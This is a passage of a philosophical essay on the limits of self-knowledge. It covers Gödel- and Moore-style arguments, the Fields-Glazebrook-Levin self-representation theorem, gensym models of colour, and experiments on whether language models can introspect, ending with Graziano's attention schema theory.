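A system can't have an account of itself that is both complete and tested, for a reason close to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A machine that knew its own program, and knew that the program produced only truths, could conclude that the program never produces a contradiction. It would then have proved its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. This result doesn't apply directly to people, because nobody draws all the consequences of what they know. But it does show that a system can have a complete description of itself and still lack any assurance that what it knows is reliable.

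### Observers without the program

Nobody has the source code of their own brain, so self-knowledge might be more like investigating a sealed machine. In 1956, Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs, without opening it. Suppose the machine has a button that has done nothing in a thousand presses. The machine may be inert, or it may contain a counter that turns on a light at press 1,001. However many tests the experimenter runs, some more complicated machine would have produced the same outputs so far.

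The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* states that no algorithm can identify every machine whose number of internal states is unknown, but that experiments can still identify a great part of them. Knowing the number of states helps a lot, because if a machine has r states that all differ in behaviour, r − 1 inputs are enough to tell any two of those states apart. Moore's result therefore rules out certainty about an arbitrary machine, but experiments can still give good evidence about a particular one.

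An observer who can look inside a system still faces a limit, because the observer is part of the world too. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an inference device as anything with a setup and a yes-or-no conclusion, both of which are facts about the world. For a scientist with a thermometer, the setup includes where the thermometer is and which question the scientist is asking, such as whether the temperature is 20 degrees. The conclusion is the scientist's answer. The device infers a quantity if, for every possible value K, some setup guarantees the right answer to "does it equal K?"

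No device can infer every yes-or-no fact. For example, a device cannot infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees it answers "is your conclusion no?" correctly. But if it concludes yes, the right answer is no, and if it concludes no, the right answer is yes.

This result doesn't depend on the laws of physics or on how powerful the device is, but it is rather modest. By itself it guarantees only one contrived question that each device can't answer, and another device can usually answer it, much as other people can describe the latest act that Ryle's self-commentator always misses. Wolpert also proves that, for a wide range of sets of facts, some device could infer every fact in the set. He therefore says that Laplace, who thought that enough knowledge of the present would make the future perfectly predictable, was wrong only "in a limited sense". A single unanswerable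 question about one's own next answer matters very little for the mismatch between introspection and brain processing.

### The theorem of Fields, Glazebrook and Levin

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) make a broader claim in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*. They divide the world into a finite system and its environment, which influence each other only through a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. This boundary acts as a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the two statistically. They assume that the boundary carries far less information than either side contains, and that the two sides are not entangled, so each has a definite state of its own.

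The system has to compare the bits arriving at its boundary with a standard before they mean anything, as someone measuring a table compares it with a metre stick. The standard has to be physical. Fields and colleagues call it a quantum reference frame, but "measuring process" is close enough here. In a brain, an example might be the circuit that sorts incoming signals into red and not red.

A measuring process that reads m bits takes many more than m bits to specify. In the simplest case, a decision tree with weighted yes-or-no branches, the number of bits needed grows in proportion to m² log₂ m. A process that reads 8 bits therefore needs on the order of 192 bits to specify, and one that reads 16 bits needs on the order of 1,024.

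The theorem has four clauses:

1. A system cannot use a measuring process to find out the size of that same process, how many bits it reads, or what output it would give for every input.
2. A system cannot use one measuring process to find out these things about another of its own measuring processes.
3. A system cannot use a measuring process to find out the size of a process in any other system, or that process's output for every input.
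4. If a system has two separate components, neither can find out the size of a measuring process in the other, or its output for every input.

The count above gives the proof for a process that examines itself. A process that reads 8 bits cannot inspect the 192 or so that make it up, so it cannot count them. Fields and colleagues add that finding out how many bits the process reads would require knowing its architecture, and that working out its full behaviour would require knowing how many bits it reads. A process cannot fully examine another in the same system either, because it doesn't read all of the other's bits. If the other process is in a different system, a boundary separates the two, and no measurement reaches the other's internal state. The same argument covers two separate components of one system, because they also have a boundary between them.

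Some steps in the proof look open to challenge, although Fields and colleagues think one could challenge the theorem only by challenging basic assumptions of physics. Eight bits can represent every number up to 255, including 192, so a process could hold the right figure for its own size. But it couldn't get that figure by inspecting all its parts at the same time through an 8-bit window. The proof about two processes in one system also seems too quick. If one process reads 8 bits and another reads 3 of the same 8, the first has access to everything the second reads. The conclusion may well survive, though, because access to the second process's input isn't access to what it does with that input.

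The self-printing program contains its own complete text, so one could object that a system might also contain a complete specification of its measuring processes. Fields and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that even a system that had the program for a process could not, in general, work out the process's behaviour. But the theorem does not prevent a system from working out the behaviour of a process that reads 8 bits and has no memory. Such a process has only 256 possible inputs, and a large enough system could store a table of all the outputs.

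Moore's result is a better answer. Suppose one part of the system runs the process on all 256 inputs and records the outputs. The table is correct so far, but the process might have a hidden counter or depend on something else in the system, and so give a different output next time. Finite testing cannot rule this out unless the system already knows a good deal about how the process works. So a system might happen to have a complete and accurate account of itself, as the self-printing program has of its text, but it could not establish this by observation. This fits the conclusion of Fields and colleagues, who accept that systems can have and use models of themselves but deny that a system can build such a model from observation alone or test it by observation.

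### Adding more levels

A system cannot get round the limit by adding a monitor that watches the measuring process. Fields and colleagues prove, as a corollary, that every system's model of its world is incomplete, meaning that the system can receive inputs the model doesn't predict, and that adding more measuring processes or higher levels cannot complete it. A monitor is one more component, with a limited channel to what it monitors and workings of its own that it doesn't represent.

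By their formula, a monitor that read all 192 bits of the 8-bit process would need on the order of 192² × log₂ 192, or about 280,000 bits, and a monitor for that monitor would need about 1.4 trillion. Real monitors would probably be much smaller because they would read only a summary, but then the account would be incomplete simply because the summary leaves things out.

A system could in theory approach perfect prediction. According to the free-energy principle, which many neuroscientists use, systems that last tend to reduce their prediction errors. Fields and colleagues argue that if a system and its environment did this until no errors remained, the two would be entangled and there would no longer be a separate system to have a model.

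Incomplete monitors are still useful. Kuchling, Fields and Levin (2022), in *Metacognition as a Consequence of Competing Evolutionary Time Scales*, use "metaprocessor" for any component that regulates another within the same system, so a thermostat is a metaprocessor for the furnace it switches on and off. The thermostat has access only to the information its channel carries, and it works equally well with a gas or an electric furnace. Kuchling and colleagues argue that when the demands of survival change on several time scales at once, a system with a metaprocessor uses less energy than one without. Better access to the regulated component improves regulation but requires more memory and computation. Evolution would therefore probably produce brains with partial models of themselves even if complete ones were possible.

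Fields and colleagues also draw the corollary that no component can act on another specifically to turn one of its measuring processes into a chosen alternative, though it can still influence the other component. They take this as evidence against a central controller in the mind. It's a reasonable objection to a controller with full knowledge of everything below it, but hardly anyone who writes about executive control in the brain believes in such a controller. Control doesn't require that knowledge, since a thermostat can control a room's temperature without determining how the furnace works.

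### Whether the theorem proves too much

The theorem limits knowledge of other systems as much as knowledge of oneself. Fields and colleagues accept this, and say that self-models are models of something else, since one component is modelling another. But neuroscientists learn a great deal about brains from outside. Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew why their split-brain patient had picked the shovel, though the patient did not. If the theorem allows scientists to learn that much about someone else's brain, it must also allow a brain to learn that much about itself.

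The theorem rules out, for both the person and outside observers, an account that is complete and that observation has shown to be complete. No neuroscientist has such an account of even a small circuit, so the theorem is compatible with the success of neuroscience. For the same reason, it can't explain why outsiders know so much that the person doesn't. The explanation must lie in how each gets information. Scientists can put electrodes into tissue, repeat an experiment hundreds of times, compare many brains and change one thing while holding the rest fixed. The processes behind speech have none of these advantages and get only what other parts of the brain send them.

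Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes a system's access to its own workings from an observer's access to them. Either one may know something the other doesn't. People can often describe their goals and strategies while knowing nothing of the neurons involved, and an observer may have trouble finding the neurons that carry out a strategy the person has just described. Koch suggests that the reverse is often true of current AI systems, where an engineer can inspect and alter internal settings that the model itself doesn't represent. Neither pattern follows from a limit that applies equally to every observer and every system.

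Fields and colleagues conclude that self-knowledge is fundamentally confabulatory, in people and in everything else, but this goes beyond what they prove. An account can be right even if it is incomplete and untested, as a phone's battery estimate usually is. The theorem does not imply that the stocking shoppers had to give false reasons. They could have learned that position mattered by looking at the researchers' results.

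The theorem also sets a much looser limit than the one people face. It allows the processes behind speech to receive a signal about which cells in some patch of the visual system are firing. People receive no such signal, but even a partial one would let the person looking at the tomato report something about their own neurons.

The same theorem covers thermostats, cells and networks of genes, and Fields and colleagues discuss examples like these. As far as anyone knows, none of them finds itself puzzling. Since the theorem holds for all of them, it can't by itself explain why a brain judges its experiences to be unlike neural activity while a thermostat makes no judgements about itself. As with the fuel gauge, missing information is not enough to produce a false belief, so the rest of the explanation has to come from how a particular system represents itself.

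## What computation explains without a self-model

A system can lack access to the processes that produce its states without having any model of itself. Philosophers call this lack of access introspective opacity. A pocket calculator that adds 36 and 59 shows 95 but not the steps it took. It is less obvious whether ordinary computation could also lead a system to report that some of its states are simple or indescribable, as people do with colours.

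### What it takes to implement a computation

Computation can explain what people report about their minds only if there is a fact about which procedures the brain carries out. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1990 that there is no such fact, because it is far too easy to match a device's physical states to a procedure's configurations. He claimed that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them would match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an interpreter, who decides to treat certain physical states as symbols.

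It is easy to match an object's physical states to the steps of a computation. For example, a procedure might alternate between two configurations, A and B. A stone warming in the sun passes through 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees. If we match the first and third temperatures to A and the others to B, the stone has gone through A, B, A, B.

Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a match has to cover what the device would have done as well as what it did. If someone had typed 36 + 60, the calculator would have shown 96. Nothing about the stone determines what it would have "computed" if it had started the day at 25 degrees, because the labels were assigned afterward. Chalmers admitted that this condition isn't enough by itself, since an object with a reliable internal clock could still meet it for some trivial procedures. He therefore added a second condition, that the device's parts must match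 the parts of the procedure. If a procedure uses eight memory cells that each hold 0 or 1, the device must have eight separate physical parts to match them, and each part's next state must depend on the others as the rules prescribe. The device has to behave correctly for all 256 possible combinations of the cells' values. A wall is very unlikely to have parts that do this for WordStar.

On Chalmers's account, which procedures a device implements depends on its causal structure, not on who is observing it. Searle had expected that a tighter definition of computation could rule out his example of a wall that runs a program. He thought the deeper problem was that nothing is a symbol unless someone uses it as one. He may be right that a calculator's "95" means ninety-five only because people read it that way. But explaining why a brain produces certain reports requires only the right causal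 structure, and any system that meets Chalmers's conditions has that structure.

Computational explanations do not require a device to represent the procedure it carries out. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) illustrates the difference with a distinction from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Both can add 36 and 59, but the reflective program could also check that both values are whole numbers and stop if one were a word.

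### Colours as symbols without parts

The computer scientist Gary Drescher, in his book *Good and Real* (2006), compared colour experiences to gensyms, a kind of symbol in the programming language Lisp. The name is short for "generated symbol". When a program needs a label that can't be confused with any other, it generates one. It can then store the gensym, attach information to it and test whether two gensyms are the same. It can't look inside one to see what it is made of. The gensym does have a physical make-up, a pattern of charges somewhere in the computer's memory, but the operations available to the program don't reach it. (Real Lisp systems give gensyms a printable name, which the comparison ignores.)

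Suppose a program has a camera. A low-level routine measures the light from each patch in view and passes on one gensym if the light is mostly long-wavelength and another if it is mostly medium-wavelength. These gensyms are labelled R and G here, but the program has no access to those letters. The rest of the program receives only the gensyms. Over time it has linked R to the word "red" and a list of things such as tomatoes and stop signs, and G to "green" and another list. Someone now asks it about a tomato and a lettuce.

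1. Are they the same colour? The program compares the two gensyms, finds that they differ and answers no.
2. What colour is the tomato? It looks up the word attached to R and answers "red".
3. How does red differ from green? If the question were about a triangle and a square, the program could count their sides. Here it finds no parts to compare. It can answer that tomatoes are red and lettuces are green, but this only lists where the colours occur. Asked about the colours themselves, it can report only that they differ.
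4. How can it tell them apart? The routine that measured the light passed on no measurements, so the program has nothing to report. It can only answer that it can.

People say much the same when asked to describe red to someone who has never seen it. If the routine had passed on wavelengths, the program could have answered the third question by saying that one light's wavelength is about 100 nanometres longer than the other's. Its inability to describe the difference comes entirely from what the routine leaves out and does not require a self-model.

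The program has found no parts in R. To conclude that R has none, and so call red *simple*, it needs a rule that whatever it can't find isn't there. The same inference misled the audience in Armstrong's magic trick. Many databases use this rule, and it works when the records are complete. If an airline's timetable lists no flight at three o'clock, there is no flight at three o'clock. The rule fails for gensyms because their make-up was never in the records. A program with this rule would report that red is simple without needing a self-model, because the rule applies to everything it looks up.

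The comparison also bears on the inverted spectrum, the idea that one person's red might look the way green looks to somebody else. If a programmer swapped R and G everywhere in the program, including its camera routine and memories, it would give the same answers as before. Two copies of the program could therefore agree that a tomato is red while using different symbols for red, and no conversation between them would reveal the difference. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, makes a similar comparison with numbers. The axioms of arithmetic fix how 3 relates to the other numbers, and different sets can play the part of 3. In the same way, he suggests, a particular physical state plays the part of red in a computational agent.

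Gensyms are a poor match for colours in one respect, because two gensyms are either the same or different, while people find red more similar to orange than to blue. Pain is an even worse match, since it comes with a strong urge to make it stop. One could attach such an urge to a gensym, as the program attaches tomatoes to R, but it would be unclear whether the urge was part of the feeling or just a consequence of it.

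### An agent that finds its colours indescribable

Buck Shlegeris wrote a program for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, that gives colours some of the structure that gensyms lack. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes how it works. Critics complain that illusionists, who think experience only seems to have the special properties people find in it, never explain in detail how this happens. Luke Muehlhauser chose some mechanisms that philosophers had proposed, and Shlegeris tried to program them.

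The agent's colours are numbers from 0 to 255, which it stores in the order it receives them. Its reasoning system receives only the sizes of the differences between those numbers. Suppose the agent has "seen" 20, then 30, then 120. The reasoning system gets the differences 10, 100 and 90. If asked whether the first colour was more like the second or the third, it correctly answers the second. If asked whether the first colour was 20, it answers that it doesn't know, because 50, 60 and 150 would have produced the same differences, and so would 200, 190 and 100.

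The reasoning system uses a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of axioms. It can check whether a statement and its negation are each consistent with the axioms. If both are, the agent answers that both are possible. Shlegeris published the code, under the same title, with an example run. When asked whether any two agents see colours the same way, the agent answered that "both that statement and its negation are possible", so it accepted the possibility of an inverted spectrum.

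The agent also judged that nobody can be wrong about their own experience, using an argument from the philosopher François Kammerer. Under the agent's axioms, someone has an illusion of a thing if they are in the same mental state as someone who correctly perceives it, but the thing isn't there. So there can be an illusion of a tomato. Someone with an illusion of *experiencing* red would be in the same mental state as a person who is experiencing red, without experiencing red. This is a contradiction, because being in that state is experiencing red. In the example run, the agent answered that an agent could have an illusion of red and that it could itself have the illusion that Buck was experiencing a colour, but that Buck could not have an illusion that he was experiencing redness.

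These judgements have different sources. The agent can't state its absolute colours because it lacks the information, just as the gensym program can't describe red. Its claim about infallibility depends on a small theory of experiences and illusions that Shlegeris wrote into the axioms. If the definition of an illusion were changed, the agent would no longer make this claim, though it would see colours exactly as before. The program shows that a few plain assumptions are enough to produce judgements that philosophers have found deep, but it gives no evidence that people reach those judgements in the same way.

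The example run also leaves out the most puzzling judgement, since it includes no question about whether experiences are physical. Shlegeris wrote that the kind of logic he was using couldn't directly express the slip in Armstrong's example. He also couldn't make the agent hold a default assumption and give it up when someone argued against it, which is how he thought most people react to the inverted spectrum. Logics with default rules exist, so the first gap may be a limit of his tools. Muehlhauser had hoped for a series of more elaborate agents that would leave people wondering what else there was to human consciousness. He decided that this would take much more work than expected, and that an explanation of ten such mechanisms would be so long that very few people would read it.

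### How language models explain their own answers

Engineers build a large language model by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, and then training it further to behave as a helpful assistant. They don't write axioms about experience for it. The model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that pass through dozens of layers, and researchers can record and change these numbers. They can compare what a model reports about its workings with the workings themselves, which is very hard to do with a person.

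*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One produced a rough total, near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

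Anthropic's researchers think the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations people write, and separately learned to do them by whatever method reduced its errors. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models also add by a method not taught in school. These models represent numbers as points on a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that they combine them much as one adds hours on a clock face.

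Much like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, the model gave a fluent, plausible and wrong account of its own processing, one that any outsider could have given. So both missing detail and false reports can appear in a system without an accurate self-model of the process it is describing. Unlike the model, a child who says "I carried the 1" is usually right, because the child did attend to that step.

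### Whether a model can introspect by reading its own output

Some of a model's reports about itself are more accurate, and researchers disagree about whether to call them introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a report counts as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. Its description included the claim that it had read the poem aloud several times, which they rejected as imitation of what human poets say.

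Comșa and Shanahan accepted a different case as a minimal example of introspection, presumably without conscious experience. A model's sampling temperature controls how random its choice of words is. Nobody trains the model to detect this setting, but it affects the text the model produces, which the model can then read. If the model reports a low temperature because the text looks tame, the temperature has caused the report through the text.

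Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this counts too much as introspection. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, the man can accurately report that he has a fever. The fever caused his report, but he hasn't introspected. For introspection, they require a process that gives a system more reliable information about its own states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

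They then tested the temperature case on four models from OpenAI and Google. They asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then to judge its own temperature. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, and those told to write a factual one nearly always reported a low one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models', and no better than chance.

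The dispute is partly about what the word "introspection" means. Comșa and Shanahan knew that the model was inferring its state from its output, and some psychologists have long thought that people often know themselves this way. Song and colleagues' condition is close to Nisbett and Wilson's standard that a report must be more accurate than an outsider's guess. If introspection means forming judgements about oneself *without* observing one's own behaviour, Song and colleagues are right that rereading one's own sentence doesn't count. The experimental result matters more, because a report that is right no more often than chance also fails the accuracy condition in the lightweight definition. Song and colleagues couldn't test the original Gemini models, which Google had withdrawn, so those models may have done better.

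### Planting a concept in a model's activity

An experimenter can rule out inference from the output by changing a model's internal state and asking about it before the model has written anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports doing this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after the same request about other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, added the bread pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

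A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the right concept, and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models reported one. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer is no, so its reports weren't just caused by a general push towards "yes".

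The model usually failed to detect the injected concept at low injection strengths. At high strengths, its output was dominated by the concept or was nonsense. In one trial, the concept "ocean" affected Opus 4.1's wording even though the model denied detecting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest with 821 concepts. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied a smaller model in detail. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) covers models that process images as well as text. All three papers distinguish detecting an injection from naming the injected concept.

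| | Model | Detected an injection | False alarms | Detected it and named the concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | not counted separately | 0 of 100 | about 20% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 54% at the best layer | 0 of 30 | at most 14% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 32% at the best layer | 0 of 50 | at most 13% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, at a low strength | 11% | 0% | 5% |
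| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 0% | 3% |

The models were much better at detecting that a concept had been injected than at identifying it. Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and three-quarters of those answers were "apple". Its other wrong answers also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whichever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model detects an anomaly and then makes up its content, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people make up their reasons. When a model names the right concept, the injection may simply have made that word more likely.

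At Qwen's best layer, injections also led it to agree to absurd suggestions. In 29% of coherent trials it reported feeling as though it had hands, which is well below its rate for injected thoughts but far above zero. The wording of the prompt also matters a good deal. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75% to 38%, while a similar document helped a Qwen model. In an even smaller Llama model, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the apparent detection to a general bias towards answering "yes".

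Macar and colleagues worked out roughly how Gemma detects injections. One group of components, called gates, pushes the model towards answering "No" by default. Components in earlier layers respond to many kinds of unusual activity and suppress the gates, and the model then answers "Yes". Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none (42% of trials) as when there was one. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes the trained model refuse requests, detection rose from 11% to 64% and false alarms rose from 0 to 7%. So the trained model could detect many more injections than it reported.

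### Whether detecting a change is introspection

A system that reports "my activity has changed" might be representing its own activity or just reacting to something odd. Singh and colleagues point out that both explanations predict the same answers in Lindsey's design, because an injection always makes the model's state unusual. They added trials with no injection, using a prompt that described the model as obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When the possible answers included manipulated text, neither model could reliably distinguish it from a change to its internal activity.

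Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, disagree that this counts against introspection. They gave models a fixed text with ten labelled words, planted a concept at one of the ten positions or nowhere, and asked which. Three models found the right position in 44%, 54% and 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. A general bias towards answering "yes" can't explain this, because it wouldn't favour the correct position. Planting random patterns of the same size didn't work. Zou and colleagues argue that if a report depends on an internal change that the text doesn't reveal, detecting an anomaly is introspective access. Their figures are somewhat flattering, since they used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. When they planted nothing, the models still picked a position in 11% to 37% of trials.

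Zou and colleagues have shown that the reports contain some information about internal activity. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent that activity as its own state. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number crosses a threshold would also pass many of these tests. If a crude self-model is enough, such a signal might qualify, much as a phone's battery estimate does. But a battery estimate is about the battery, whereas a signal that responds the same way to a strange prompt and to a planted concept seems to be about strangeness in general.

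A state can also have a large effect on a model without showing up in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes planting a pain-related state in a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could detect it at the point where the answer formed. They could also train the model to name it without error. But when they simply asked about it, in many different ways, the model reported it hardly more often than in control trials, and the only excess was 2.2 percentage points. This is a clear example of introspective opacity, in which information is present and affects behaviour but isn't connected to the report.

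### The same program on different hardware

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, identifies experience with the causal structure of a physical system, so under this theory running the right program is not enough for experience. The theory measures integration by how much a whole affects itself beyond what its parts do separately. Suppose two cells each copy the other's last state. Cutting the connection between them makes their next states unpredictable, so the pair is integrated. If each cell instead copies its own last state, a cut between them changes nothing, so the pair is not integrated and has no experience as a pair.

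Integrated information theory implies that a conventional computer that simulated a brain perfectly would have almost no experience, even if it gave all the same reports. According to the theory, experience depends on the causal structure of the hardware, and in a computer the simulated neurons don't act on one another directly. A processor fetches a few numbers from memory, computes new ones and stores them. Chalmers thinks that anything with the right causal organisation has the experience, even if its parts affect one another through a processor. It is hard to see how an experiment could settle this disagreement. For any fixed number of steps, engineers can replace a network with loops by a larger one without loops that gives the same outputs, and the theory implies that the network without loops has no experience. It also implies that a large enough grid of very simple components could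 be more conscious than a person, which Tononi accepts and many critics think absurd.

The theory changes the explanation of the mismatch less than it may seem to. The gensym program would give the same answers about red on either kind of hardware, for the same reasons. The theory is compatible with that explanation and conflicts only with the further claim that running the program would produce an experience of red. In *Computational Modeling and Consciousness 5*, Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac propose that researchers use successful models to find out what consciousness is *not*. They argue that even a program that reproduced everything relevant to consciousness wouldn't show that consciousness is computation, though it might change people's intuitions. They think some aspects of consciousness will probably resist computational modelling altogether, though the gensym program suggests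 that the inability to describe a state can be modelled.

### Where the idea of being aware comes from

The gensym program can report that the tomato is red. To report that it *sees* red, it also needs the word "see" and a rule for applying that word to itself. Without them, it would sort tomatoes from lettuces just as well and still be unable to describe the difference. The opacity of its states doesn't lead it to represent itself as aware of anything, because a system can be unable to inspect a state without representing that it is in that state.

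Shlegeris's agent has a notion of experience because he wrote one into its axioms. Language models readily write about awareness, but they were trained on text by people who already had the idea, so their output can't show how a system would arrive at it. Presumably no one built the idea into people, and computation alone doesn't explain how they got it.

Perhaps a system could work out that it sees by observing others. A robot competing for food would do better if it tracked which rivals could see the food and which had a wall in the way. It could then apply this notion of seeing to itself, and report that it sees a tomato because nothing stands between the tomato and its camera. The report would be true, and the robot would by then have a crude self-model. But it would have no reason to think that its seeing was anything more than a clear line between the camera and the tomato.

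## The attention schema: a simplified model of one's own attention

The food-seeking robot had a dull idea of seeing because it only needed to track who had a clear view of what. Brains have something more complicated to track, because at any moment they process a few of the available signals in depth and neglect the rest. A person whose brain monitored this process might describe it in stranger terms than they would a line of sight. The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks this is why people say they have experiences. According to his attention schema theory, first published with Sabine Kastner in 2011, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and people draw on that model when they say they are aware of something.

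### Attention and the body schema

In everyday speech, attention is whatever someone is concentrating on. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) uses the word as neuroscientists do, to mean a competition between signals in the brain. A person sitting at a table receives signals from an apple, a plate and the wall behind the table, which is more than the brain can process in depth. These signals compete in the circuits of the eye and at every later stage. The winning signals grow stronger, suppress the others, and have more effect on memory, decisions and movement. A flash of light can win because it is bright, and a goal can also affect the outcome, as when someone is hungry and looking for fruit. Attention can shift without the eyes moving, as when someone stares at an apple while attending to footsteps in the hall or to a sum in their head.

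Controlling this competition poses some of the same problems as controlling an arm. To reach for a cup, the brain has to send the muscles different commands depending on where the arm already is. It therefore keeps a running estimate of the body's shape and position, which neuroscientists call the body schema. This is how people know, with their eyes closed, whether their arm is up or down. The body schema is crude. It leaves out blood vessels and individual muscles, and it is sometimes wrong. If it puts the hand ten centimetres to the left of its true position, the reach will miss by about that much. People can still move a numb arm they can't see, but it wavers and overshoots. Graziano and Webb mention that women who wore feathered hats learned to get into cars without crushing the feathers, which suggests that their body schema had grown to include the hat.

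In engineering, a controller generally works better if it has a model of what it controls. Graziano infers from this that the brain probably has an attention schema, a model of what attention is, what it does and what it is currently on. He predicts that someone whose attention schema is missing or mistaken can still attend to things, but less steadily, just as a person with a numb arm can still move it, but less steadily.

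### From the apple to the report of an experience

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) traces two remarks by an imaginary man called Bob back through his brain. Bob's first remark is "There's an apple in front of me. It's red." It has an uncontroversial history:

1. The apple reflects light into Bob's eyes.
2. His visual system automatically builds a model of the apple. The model simplifies, because the apple reflects a complicated mix of wavelengths and the visual system reduces this to a colour. Bob has no control over it and can't decide to see a banana.
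3. A network that deals in concepts receives this information, and Bob has the thought that there is a red apple.
4. His speech network turns the thought into commands to his muscles.

Bob can't report something unless information about it gets into this chain. For example, his brain has a complicated pattern of blood flow, but as far as anyone knows, no neurons turn that pattern into information he could think or talk about, so he can't tell by introspection where the blood is flowing.

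Bob then adds that he has a subjective experience of the apple. Again, his speech network must have received this from a thought, and the thought must have been based on some information. Information about the apple isn't enough, because it describes only the apple. Graziano concludes that Bob's brain must contain another automatic model, which represents Bob as experiencing something. This leaves the question of which real thing the model represents.

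Graziano looks for something that neurons can detect, that roughly resembles experience as people describe it, and that changes whenever their reports of experience change. He thinks attention fits best. It consists of changes in neural signals, so other neurons can respond to it. Like experience as people describe it, attention singles out an object and makes it available for choice and memory. And if Bob says he wasn't conscious of a road sign, he almost certainly wasn't attending to it. So the second remark arises in the same way as the first, with Bob's attention replacing the apple and the attention schema replacing the visual model.

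Graziano (2016), in *Consciousness Engineered*, makes the same case by building an imaginary robot in stages. With a model of the apple and a language system, the robot can say what is on the table but cannot answer whether it is aware of the apple. Adding a model of itself lets it say how tall it is and where it grew up, but it still has no information about any mental relation between itself and the apple. Once it has a model of its attention, it can answer that it has a mental hold on the apple. The same model would also work for attention to a sound, a memory or an emotion, which would explain why being aware of a smell and being aware of a sum seem like the same sort of state.

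Chalmers asked why the brain would model attention in particular, when it might model representation in general. Graziano answered that people don't report being conscious of everything their brains represent. Their reports correspond to what they attend to, just as the brain's model of an arm corresponds to the arm and not to moving objects in general.

The theory gives a fairly simple account of awareness of awareness. The attention schema is always active, even while a cook is absorbed in slicing a tomato. When somebody asks, the cook uses it to form the thought "I see the tomato". The theory would also explain blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual parts of the brain say that they see nothing but can guess what is in front of them with accuracy well above chance. Their brains would have information about the object but none about their attention to it.

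### How a model could leave attention without a body

Graziano (2019), in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, suggests taking a textbook account of attention and deleting all the information that a brain doesn't need. This removes the neurons and synapses, the names of brain regions and the distinctions between types of attention. The remaining account describes a thing inside the person that can take hold of an apple, or of the thought that 2 + 2 = 4, making it vivid and letting the person react to it and remember it. This thing has a rough location but no weight, texture or moving parts. People who had only this information would say that they had a non-physical grasp of things, which is more or less what people do say.

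Kammerer objected that, as with the fuel gauge, leaving something out isn't the same as denying it. A model that only omits neurons should leave people thinking that experience has a weight and size they don't yet know, but most people think it has none. Graziano replied with the example of a tap on the shoulder. The brain's model of the tap includes its location, pressure and duration, but nothing about taste. Nobody concludes that the tap has an unknown taste, because taste doesn't apply to taps. He thinks physical properties seem not to apply to experience for the same reason.

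This explains why people don't wonder what an experience weighs, but not why they find experience mysterious. People aren't usually baffled when something lacks a property, such as a tap having no taste. A comparison with the arm may explain the mystery better. People can see and touch their arms as well as feel where they are, so they learn that the arm they feel is their physical arm. They can't see their own attention, so they have no everyday way to match what the attention schema represents with anything physical. This explanation fits Graziano's theory but adds a premise to it.

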